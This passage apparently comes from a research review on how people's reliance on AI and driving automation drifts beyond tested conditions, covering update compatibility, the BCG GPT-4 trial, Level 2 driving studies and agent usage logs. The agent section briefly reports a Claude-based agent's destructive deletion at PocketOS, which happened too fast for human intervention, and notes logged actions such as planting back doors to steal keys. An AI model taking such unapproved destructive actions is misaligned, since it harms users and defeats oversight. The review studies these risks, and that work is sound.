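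Users can also look for a system's limits themselves. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes people who tried an AI on seemingly obvious moves before deciding what else to leave to it. Failure on such a move is a useful warning, but success is weak evidence that the AI can do harder or unfamiliar work.

### Updates that make experience out of date

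A user's knowledge of a system's limits can become outdated when the developer changes the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, called this a problem of compatibility between an update and the user's earlier experience. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), illustrates it with a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its predictions for them.

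Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the label themselves for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

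Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, Marvin's remaining errors were a subset of its old ones, such as errors on small blue squares, and the teams' results improved. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Those teams did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because the players had to learn a new pattern of errors.

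Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. Suppose the doctor's AI handles 1,000 patients. The old version gets 950 right and the new one 980, and all 20 of the new version's errors are on patients the old one got right. Then C is 930/950, or about 98%. Despite this high score, all 20 errors could concern elderly patients, for whom the doctor no longer checks the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and a particular user trusted it. Developers can calculate the overall score from test data, but they rarely know which answers each user has stopped checking.

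Ordinary retraining can make a model wrong on many cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital. The second model performed better every time, but it got only 40% to 76% of the first model's correct answers right, a measure called compatibility. Most products start with a stronger model, so their updates may disrupt users less. Developers can also add a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty raised compatibility with little loss of performance, while a strong one reduced performance more.

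Marvin's job stayed the same throughout, so the game tests players' existing knowledge of a familiar task and doesn't show them moving to a new one. It is still relevant to validated conditions, because a developer who compares only average scores could keep the same list of conditions after an update that made the system unsafe in one of them.

The closest evidence on language models comes from chat logs. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then started using GPT-4, and concludes that a new model may lead users to explore again. If so, people could be most inclined to try new kinds of work just after an upgrade. But these users chose to switch, and the analysis measured how varied their wording was, which can change even if they give the model the same tasks.

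### Relying on a system beyond its ability

Other experiments gave people tasks the system could not handle and measured the harm to their work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a business case that asked which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would struggle without careful guidance.

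Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups is less certain than the difference between either of them and the group without AI. But the course did not help, perhaps because it taught people to use the tool effectively when this task required them to doubt it.

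The consultants with AI also finished sooner, by 18% if they hadn't taken the course and 30% if they had. Graders who didn't know the right answer found their recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have had trouble catching the errors.

The other 385 consultants worked on product ideas, which suited GPT-4. Those who used it completed about 12% more tasks and produced better work. Different people did the two kinds of task, so the trial doesn't show whether success with product ideas would have made anyone trust GPT-4 more on the business case. It also covers only one difficult case, which a current model might well solve.

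People can rely on a system too much even when they know its limits. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable automation that still required supervision. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

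Victor and colleagues, who all worked at Volvo Cars, concluded that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. After half an hour of smooth driving, they had apparently come to expect the car to cope. A camera that checks the driver's gaze would not have detected the problem. The 28% applies to a staged emergency after an uneventful drive and does not measure crash rates on real roads. Delayed reactions also appeared in the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, where drivers using partial automation began their first manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves.

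### From the laboratory to everyday use

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so they can conclude that access to GPT-4 caused the consultants' extra errors and that a human-like presentation caused some participants to delegate too much to the AI. Records of ordinary use rarely support such conclusions, because people who choose a new feature may differ from those who don't.

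The findings about people probably also apply to current models. Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant's answers, and Anthis and colleagues produced the tool's errors deliberately, so neither result depends on what a particular model could do. The best-supported finding is that people carry their judgments of an AI system over from one task to another. There is good evidence that people use human difficulty to predict what AI can do, but mixed evidence that they do so when deciding how to use it. Researchers have to test each new model to find out which tasks are beyond its ability.

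The experiments give only indirect evidence about upgrades. Bansal and colleagues changed a system partway through, but only its accuracy and pattern of errors. None of these experiments gave a system a new tool or let it work for longer without approval. Many participants also learned straight away whether an answer was right. Someone who delegates an afternoon's work to an agent may not discover a mistake for days, so misplaced trust could last longer than it did in the laboratory.

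The experiments also cannot show how often people use AI outside the validated conditions, because the researchers chose the tasks. Access to GPT-4 without the course lowered the share of correct answers on the business case by about 14 percentage points. If 5% of a firm's cases were like that one, using AI on them would add about 0.7 wrong recommendations for every 100 cases the firm handled, compared with about 5.6 if 40% were. Estimating that share requires records of how people use these systems when researchers don't choose the tasks.

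## How drivers use partial automation on the road

Researchers study how people use partial automation in everyday driving by lending them cars fitted with cameras for weeks at a time. One such study comes close to an experiment on an upgrade, because the carmaker changed the software twice during the study.

In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers came from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Volvo's manual recommends the car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, for long trips on highways and other limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave only by ramps. The car doesn't prevent drivers from using it on other roads.

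An earlier version of the study, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), describes the two updates. The first, in June 2017, kept the steering active in places where it used to cut out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The second, in July 2018, made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. Ten people (group A) drove before either update, ten (group B) between the two, and nine (group C) after both.

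Analysts then reviewed the video and noted when drivers were doing something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of driving time that drivers spent on these activities.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original software) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
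| B (after the first update) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (after both updates) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually, but by the second half of the month they were more distracted with it. Group C spent, from the beginning, about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other activities.

Group C's carelessness may not have come from the better software, because the researchers also changed how they recruited and trained drivers. The first 20 drivers had to commute five days a week with at least half an hour of highway driving each way, while group C drivers had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week. Training for groups A and B mainly covered where the system works and what its limits are, while group C's mainly covered its benefits. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial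 automation systems* (2024), Reagan acknowledges that the team "couldn't say for sure" that the software explained the differences.

The figures for groups A and B also come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group A used it for one hour, and its rise on this combined measure could be due to chance. Group C's figures are more reliable because they come from about 26 hours with the system on.

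Based on the hours Reagan and colleagues recorded, Pilot Assist was on for about 7% of group A's driving time, 10% of group B's and 35% of group C's. The small difference between A and B suggests that the first update did little by itself to increase use, even though it let the feature work in more places. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* reports a larger increase for the same model of car, from 11% of freeway miles before a software update to 20% after it.

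That increase was on freeways, where Volvo intended drivers to use the feature, so it was an increase in use within the intended domain. The distraction figures also come only from limited-access roads, at speeds above 25 mph. They measure inattention within that domain and don't show whether either update led anyone to try Pilot Assist in town.

### Use beyond the intended roads and weather

Evidence on use outside the operational design domain (ODD) is more limited, partly because the domain itself is hard to define. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues reviewed the Tesla Model S owner's manual and found that each feature had its own speed range and list of conditions. Many of these ranges and conditions changed between versions 7 and 8 of the software, so an owner who had learned the limits of one version could be wrong about the next.

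Seppelt and colleagues divide the conditions into two kinds. Drivers who know the route can anticipate "static" conditions, such as tunnels, tollbooths and junctions. "Dynamic" conditions, such as how visible the lane markings are, can change within seconds, so a driver who wants to respect these limits has to keep checking them or follow a cruder rule, such as using the system only on highways in daylight.

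In a survey of Tesla owners in the Boston area, seven of the 13 who completed the questionnaire (54%) reported frequently using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, in rain or snow. Tesla warned in the manual that both conditions impair Autopilot's performance. Six of the 13 had learned about Autopilot from the manual.

The 54% is very imprecise because it comes from only 13 owners. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 25% to 81%. The answers also don't show how many miles these owners drove in bad weather with Autopilot on, or whether they knew about the warning. Seppelt and colleagues considered it possible that some drivers don't know the limits and that others know them and go ahead anyway.

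Farah, Bhusari and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain of Lane Keeping*, tested whether drivers could tell when a steering system was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Nineteen people drove a Tesla Model S for 55 kilometres on public roads in the Netherlands, with a safety driver on board. After each of four situations, the participants judged whether it lay inside the system's ODD, outside it, or somewhere in between. The researchers compared the answers with Tesla's manual.

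| Situation | Status according to the manual | Drivers who misjudged it |
|---|---|---|
| City road without edge markings | Outside | 68.7% |
| Motorway exit | May or may not work | 81.2% |
| Tunnel | Inside | 12.5% |
| Curve | Inside | 6.25% |

No driver judged all four places correctly. Drivers mostly erred by believing that the system was suited to situations it wasn't designed for. Experience of driving a Tesla made no significant difference. Farah and colleagues suggest that drivers may have made these errors because they could switch the system on in all four places. If a feature is available on a road, people may reasonably assume that the maker intends them to use it there.

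Farah and colleagues also estimated how risky the car's position in its lane was. For each road boundary, such as a kerb or a wall, they calculated

R = ½kMV² × max(e^(−r/D), 0.001)

The first part is the energy of a possible crash, which depends on the car's mass M, its speed V towards the boundary, and a factor k for the boundary's rigidity (0.1 for a painted line, 0.7 for a concrete tunnel wall). The second part represents the chance of a crash, which falls with distance r from the boundary at a rate set by D.

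Average peak risk was highest on the unmarked city road, where the car drifted towards the middle of the road. The tunnel came second, although it was inside the operational design domain (ODD), because hitting a concrete wall would be so severe. The only clear statistical differences were between the curve and each of the other three situations. Leaving the ODD made the car hold its lane less well, but the ODD's boundary did not cleanly separate safe driving from risky driving. The risk calculation leaves out other vehicles, which may be the main danger near an exit.

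This experiment measured what drivers believed on a route the researchers had chosen. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) examined where people use the system when they can choose for themselves. It analysed data from ten Dutch drivers who were new to Level 2, three in a Tesla and seven in a BMW. They drove manually for a month and then had about two months or more in which they could use the automation as they liked.

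On highways, the Tesla drivers had both steering and speed control on for 63% of the time and the BMW drivers for 57%. On roads with speed limits below 70 km/h (about 43 mph), they had both on for under 8% of the time, and Stapel and colleagues describe use on urban roads as incidental rather than habitual. Use changed little over 12 weeks. IIHS likewise found that American drivers used automation for a far smaller share of miles on other roads than on freeways.

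These figures suggest that most drivers use the system mainly on the roads it suits, even if, like Farah's participants, they might misjudge its limits when asked. The share of automated driving that takes place on slower roads can still be above 8%, because it depends on how much time people spend on each kind of road. If a driver spends equal time on highways and slower roads, and uses automation for 60% of the highway time and 8% of the rest, about 12% of the automated time is on slower roads. If the driver spends twice as long on slower roads as on highways, it is about 21%. Speed limits are also only a rough guide to the ODD, since a highway in heavy snow may be outside it.

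### Drivers who hold back when driving is demanding

The fullest evidence that drivers use automation selectively comes from Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues' *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023). They lent 30 Salt Lake City area commuters who had never used Level 2 one of five car models each for six to eight weeks. The commuters used Level 2 more than 70% of the time on the interstate, and this share did not change significantly from week to week.

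Cooper and colleagues then counted the adverse conditions present at each point, such as slow traffic, bad weather, roadworks or emergency vehicles. Drivers used automation most when there were none, less when there was one, and least when there were two or more. Bad weather rarely made the system switch itself off, so drivers must have made most of these decisions about when to use it themselves.

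This finding suggests that drivers trust automation more in some conditions than in others, but it doesn't show that they stay inside the ODD. Slow traffic was the most common adverse condition, and some systems handle it well. Stapel and colleagues found that highway use peaked both in stop-and-go traffic and at high speed. The commuters may have been responding to how hard the driving felt, which only partly matches the limits in the manual.

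A group of drivers interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) seemed to use a similar rule of thumb. They were comfortable with automation on familiar highway commutes but distrusted it around crowds of pedestrians. One said that on the highway "you can sing and dance and eat dinner," as long as you hold the wheel and watch the road. A driver who chooses carefully where to use the system can thus still be relaxed about supervising it.

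Cooper and colleagues also challenged the evidence on inattention. Most studies compare driving with automation to the manual driving people do when they choose not to use it. If drivers switch the system on when the road is quiet, they might have been more likely to eat or send a message at those times even without it. Researchers could then mistake the effect of quiet roads for an effect of automation.

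To deal with this, the researchers chose one day a week at random on which each participant had to drive manually. They compared automated driving both with these days and with the manual driving participants had chosen:

- Compared with chosen manual driving, drivers using automation showed more signs of fatigue, sent more text messages and did more secondary tasks overall.
- Compared with the assigned manual days, the only clear increase was in listening to the radio.

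The assigned days are the better comparison, because the participants had not picked the easy stretches for one condition and the hard ones for the other. Reagan and colleagues had no assigned days, so some of the extra distraction they saw with Pilot Assist may reflect when drivers chose to use it. That choice would not easily explain why distraction in group B rose during the month only with automation on, unless those drivers also became more selective about when to use it. But the later figure is based on only nine minutes of distraction, so the rise may be largely chance.

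Cooper and colleagues' findings on secondary tasks match those of a larger American project. According to Stapel and colleagues' summary of the research behind NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 drivers spent about 60% of the observed time on secondary tasks whether or not automation was on. They also looked away from the road about as much with automation on as with it off.

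In Cooper's study, however, the cars' warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road became more frequent over the weeks, and some drivers received nearly two a minute. Cooper and colleagues interpret this as a sign that drivers became more relaxed about supervising the system with practice. (IIHS also found that Tesla drivers learned to keep such warnings from escalating.) AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* describes the experimental part of the same project, in which drivers seemed to pay more attention with automation than without it. After six weeks of practice, though, they paid less attention than before when using automation on undemanding roads.

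The 70% figure also needs care, because the researchers analysed only interstate driving. Like the Volvo study's results, it describes behaviour on roads that suit the system, and doesn't show how often participants used automation on the way to the interstate. The researchers also encouraged participants to use automation on the interstate whenever they felt comfortable, and recruited only people with a regular interstate commute and no recent at-fault accidents.

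### What owners report

People who borrow a car from researchers know they are being filmed and may behave better than owners do. Surveys avoid this problem but depend on what people are willing and able to report. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used one of three systems. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required drivers to keep their hands on it.

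Mueller and colleagues asked owners whether they were comfortable letting the car drive itself while they weren't watching the road, which no Level 2 system is designed for. Even so, 53% of Super Cruise users said yes, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The researchers then asked those who said yes which roads they felt this way on. The table converts their answers into approximate shares of all the users surveyed.

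| Comfortable not watching the road | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any conditions | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways | 50% | 32% | 9% |
| Free-flowing traffic on major roads with traffic lights | 7% | 21% | 4% |
| Low-speed local roads | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Bad weather | 3% | 5% | 2% |

In the first two rows, which mostly concern inattention inside the domain, Super Cruise users were the most relaxed. On roads with traffic lights, Autopilot users were about three times as likely as Super Cruise users to be comfortable not watching. A single figure for "treating the car as self-driving" would hide this difference, and a carmaker trying to reduce the risk would need to know whether its customers' problem was inattention inside the domain or outside it.

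The owners also reported doing more things besides driving when their system was on. Among Super Cruise users, 49% said they at least sometimes texted with it on, compared with 14% with it off. The figures were 44% and 18% for Autopilot, and 19% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist. Mueller and colleagues think the design of each system probably contributes to such differences between systems, but their survey can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of who bought it. For example, 25% of the Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise users.

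How owners took the survey may also have affected their answers. Most Super Cruise users took part by phone (180 of 200), while most Autopilot users took part online (135 of 202), and people may admit more in a web form than to an interviewer. About 6% of Autopilot users reported sleeping at the wheel at least sometimes with the system off, which is hard to believe and suggests that some respondents did not take the questions seriously.

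Drivers who say they feel comfortable using a system on some roads may also not use it there. At the time, General Motors restricted hands-free driving with Super Cruise to mapped freeways and trunk roads, so the 12% of its users who felt comfortable on local roads were almost certainly not describing regular hands-free driving there. They may have misunderstood the question or been thinking of what the car could do if it were allowed to.

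Surveys like this are good evidence that many regular users misunderstand their own role. The sample is selective, because Mueller and colleagues excluded owners who never or almost never used the automation. The survey also doesn't measure how many miles people drive without watching the road, or how many of those miles are outside the domain. The camera footage from the Dutch study is better evidence of where people use automation, although the study included only ten drivers.

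### Crashes and insurance claims

If partial automation greatly changed the risk of driving, crash statistics might eventually show it. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence from insurance claims and police records that partial automation prevents crashes.

The insurance data came from the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, which collects claims from insurers covering 85% of American private passenger vehicles. It compared cars with different combinations of features. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, brought no further reduction, and neither did adding ProPILOT Assist. Among BMWs and Minis, claims for damage to others were down by 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control,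 but BMW's partial automation added no statistically significant benefit.

Insurance claims don't record the type of road or whether the system was on, so Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 17 states. These let her look at highways separately and focus on the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. The Nissan results looked promising at first. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 54% lower for those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system. The rate with ProPILOT Assist was therefore about 17% lower than the rate with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control.

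Cicchino then compared the results on fast and slow roads. Drivers mostly use partial automation on fast roads, so a real benefit should be larger there, but the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads. It was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from the headlights, or from other differences between the cars and their buyers. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on either type of road.

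The comparison between fast and slow roads shows that knowing where drivers are likely to use a system can expose a false benefit. The comparison doesn't establish that partial automation is harmless or useless. The cars were between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may work better. Some drivers may have crashed because they stopped paying attention, while others avoided a crash because the car kept its lane, and the two effects could cancel out. Individual fatal crashes have drawn much attention to inattentive drivers, but they can't show whether partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes either.

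Low use also makes any effect on crashes hard to detect. Suppose drivers use the system for 10% of their miles and it reduces crashes by a fifth on those miles. Their total crashes would fall by only 2%, and better headlights could easily have a larger effect. Harm from using the system outside the conditions it was designed for would be even harder to detect, because it would affect only a small part of that 10%. Detecting it would require crash records that show both whether the system was on and whether the car was within those conditions.

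## How people extend the use of AI agents and chatbots

A company that runs an AI agent can log everything the agent does, whereas crash records rarely show whether a driving system was switched on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of such logs from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is the public API, which other firms use to build Anthropic's models into their own products. In the API data, the researchers could examine only single tool calls, such as one edit to a file, without knowing which calls belonged to the same job. For privacy reasons, a Claude model classified the records and the researchers did not read them.

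### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months studied. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn that long would come up roughly once in 250 sessions.

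After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the researchers suspect that the longest turns shortened because newcomers changed the mix of users and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

Turns may have grown longer because users gave the agent bigger jobs of the same kind, rather than new kinds of task. A faster model would also shorten turns even if the jobs stayed the same. But length alone can take an agent outside its validated conditions, as with the 200-step task earlier.

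Experienced users also approved fewer actions one by one. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

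That is plausible, but the figures are averages over people with similar experience. They don't show whether the users who auto-approve are the same ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks, which need more human input. And stepping in works only if the user is watching and has time to act, and the PocketOS deletion happened too quickly for that.

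The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 12% of these stops, it asked for missing credentials or access. The PocketOS agent, which also used a Claude model, didn't stop at a similar problem. An average rate of stopping is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will stop when it matters.

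### Why autonomy grew

Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic's researchers argue that it would have jumped with each release if better models had caused the increase. They infer that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap they call a "deployment overhang". The company's internal data support this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

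However, smooth growth is only weak evidence that upgrades have no effect. People take different amounts of time to discover what a new model can do. If one user starts giving the agent longer tasks in the first week after a release and another in the sixth, the upgrade produces a gradual rise. Measuring an overhang by finished tasks also doesn't show whether anyone has tested the agent with a particular firm's data and permissions.

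Growing trust would explain why the use of auto-approve rises with experience. Some of the rise may also come from users taking time to find the setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

Selection could also explain part of the difference in auto-approve use between heavy users and beginners. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start. If so, comparing them with beginners exaggerates how much people change with experience.

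*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity. The average user in the first group to get access gave the agent nine times as many tasks as the average user in the last group. Part of the gap may reflect the first group's extra 12 weeks of access, but keen users also tend to adopt new tools early.

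Companies also change their products and push people to use them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. During the study period, OpenAI launched desktop apps, opened Codex to free accounts and released an update for office work. Within OpenAI, functions such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions and a campaign to adopt Codex at the time, so the jump seems to be due more to the organisational pressure Woods described than to trust that individuals built up alone.

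All four explanations fit the usage data, and several are probably true at once. A developer could separate them by giving a new version to a random half of its users a month early and comparing what the two halves ask the agent to do, but none of these studies did this.

### What agents do and how much harm they could cause

Nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API came from software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

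These figures are reassuring up to a point. The model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). However, a person may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

Counting individual actions also makes irreversible work look rarer than it is. If an agent edits files 99 times and then emails a customer, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, but the job still ends with a step that can't be undone. Reversible actions can also do damage, as in the outage at PocketOS.

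The model also scored the risk of each action from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, and putting fixes into live web applications scored 3.6. Hiding back doors in software to steal access keys scored highest, at 6.0. The researchers expect that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, which look the same in the logs as real attacks. The scores can be used to compare actions, but they don't estimate the chance of harm.

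People extend AI agents by giving them tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It sorts them into tools that read data, analyse it, or change something, such as a file or a bank balance. The share of use that went to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

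Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Validated conditions are especially hard to define for these tools. A developer can list and test what a tool for sending one cryptocurrency does, but a tool that clicks a mouse can do almost anything a person can do on a computer. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents called the tools, so the 65% describes the abilities people added rather than what agents did.

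### Work outside the user's own field

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tracks how the use of Claude Code changed across about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users worked in management, sales and law.

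Codex users also began to delegate larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

People who send more requests have more chances to include a hard one, so heavier use could account for some of this. If a user sends n requests and a share q of them are that hard, the chance of sending at least one is

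1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q had stayed the same, the rise from 2.1% to 25.6% would have required about 14 times as many requests. That many requests would also have raised the share of users who sent at least one task of an hour or more from 35.4% to over 99%, but it rose only to 70.2%. The calculation is rough because it treats all users as equally active, but it suggests that the requests themselves became harder.

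Neither trend proves that people used AI systems outside their validated conditions. OpenAI first designed Codex for software development, so drafting a memo with it goes beyond its original purpose. But OpenAI later released an update for that kind of work, and may have tested it first.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Jeremy Yang, Jerry Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of an upgrade. It compares how 8,000 people used two Perplexity products in the same months. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that can write files, run code and operate other services. After each user was assigned to an occupation, 50% of Search requests and 59% of Computer requests fell outside it. The gap was 19 percentage points for people in management and 1 point for people in financial services.

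Part of the gap may come from the method. The researchers inferred each person's occupation from the topics they had searched for most, which makes Search requests more likely to match that occupation. They also sorted Search requests using topic labels but Computer requests using a language model. People chose which product to use for each task, so the comparison can't separate new work from old work that they moved to the agent.

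The same study reports that 23% of Computer requests involved at least one occupational task that never appeared in the same people's Search requests. This is not a direct measure of new work, because the study checked requests against a catalogue of 18,796 tasks but sampled only 5,000 Search requests, so many tasks would be missing from the sample by chance.

Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, avoided the first problem by using the occupations ChatGPT users reported. Of more than 800,000 work messages, 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation, 21.8% concerned the user's own, and the rest were generic work such as writing emails. Customer service workers, designers and human resources staff used ChatGPT most often for other occupations' tasks. According to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), the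 researchers say they can't tell whether AI created this work or helped people with duties they already had. For example, a designer at a three-person company may already have been writing its advertisements.

People can use an agent for work outside their occupation and still be within the conditions it was validated for. A model doesn't write worse code because a lawyer asked for it. But the lawyer may be less able than a programmer to notice a mistake, which matters if the developer tested the agent only with programmers checking its work.

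In Anthropic's records, knowing the task seems to matter more for success than job title. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. The gap by expertise was wider, with verified success in 15% of sessions for people a classifier rated as novices at the task and 28% to 33% for those it rated intermediate or better. However, the ratings overlap with the outcome because they were based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A competent person could therefore be rated a novice because the session went badly.

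### Agents that shop and send email

Perplexity's Comet browser shows how quickly a developer can widen access to an agent that acts in a person's name. Its agent can send emails, book flights and buy goods. Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. It then extended access to $20 subscribers in August, students in September and everyone on 2 October, less than three months after the first release.

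Yang and colleagues found that 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Shopping for goods made up 9%. Helping with course exercises was the most common single task, also at 9%, and some teachers would presumably object to it even if the answers were right. People mostly stayed with the same topic from one request to the next, but over longer periods their use shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. Mistakes may do more harm in these areas, though Yang and colleagues did not measure that harm.

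Tests of harder tasks give some reason for concern. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark published in August, tests browser agents on complex tasks that span several websites. Comet fully completed 6% of them, although on average it got further through the tasks than the other agents, with a partial score of 48%. Half-finished research can be useful because the user can complete it, but a half-finished booking may be worse than none. Many of the requests Yang and colleagues recorded were simpler, such as summarising a page or finding a product, so 6% is not an estimate of how often Comet succeeds for its users.

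### Why logs can't show whether a use was tested

A log shows what people did with an agent. To tell whether they did it outside the validated conditions, someone also has to know what the developer tested, and developers publish little about that. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as it stood at the end of 2025:

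- Only four had a system card, meaning a developer's report on testing and risks, written for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests.
- For 23, there was no public information about testing by outsiders.
- Nine reported scores on tests of what the agent can do.

Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, one of the agents with the most autonomy. Tests of the underlying model are not a substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

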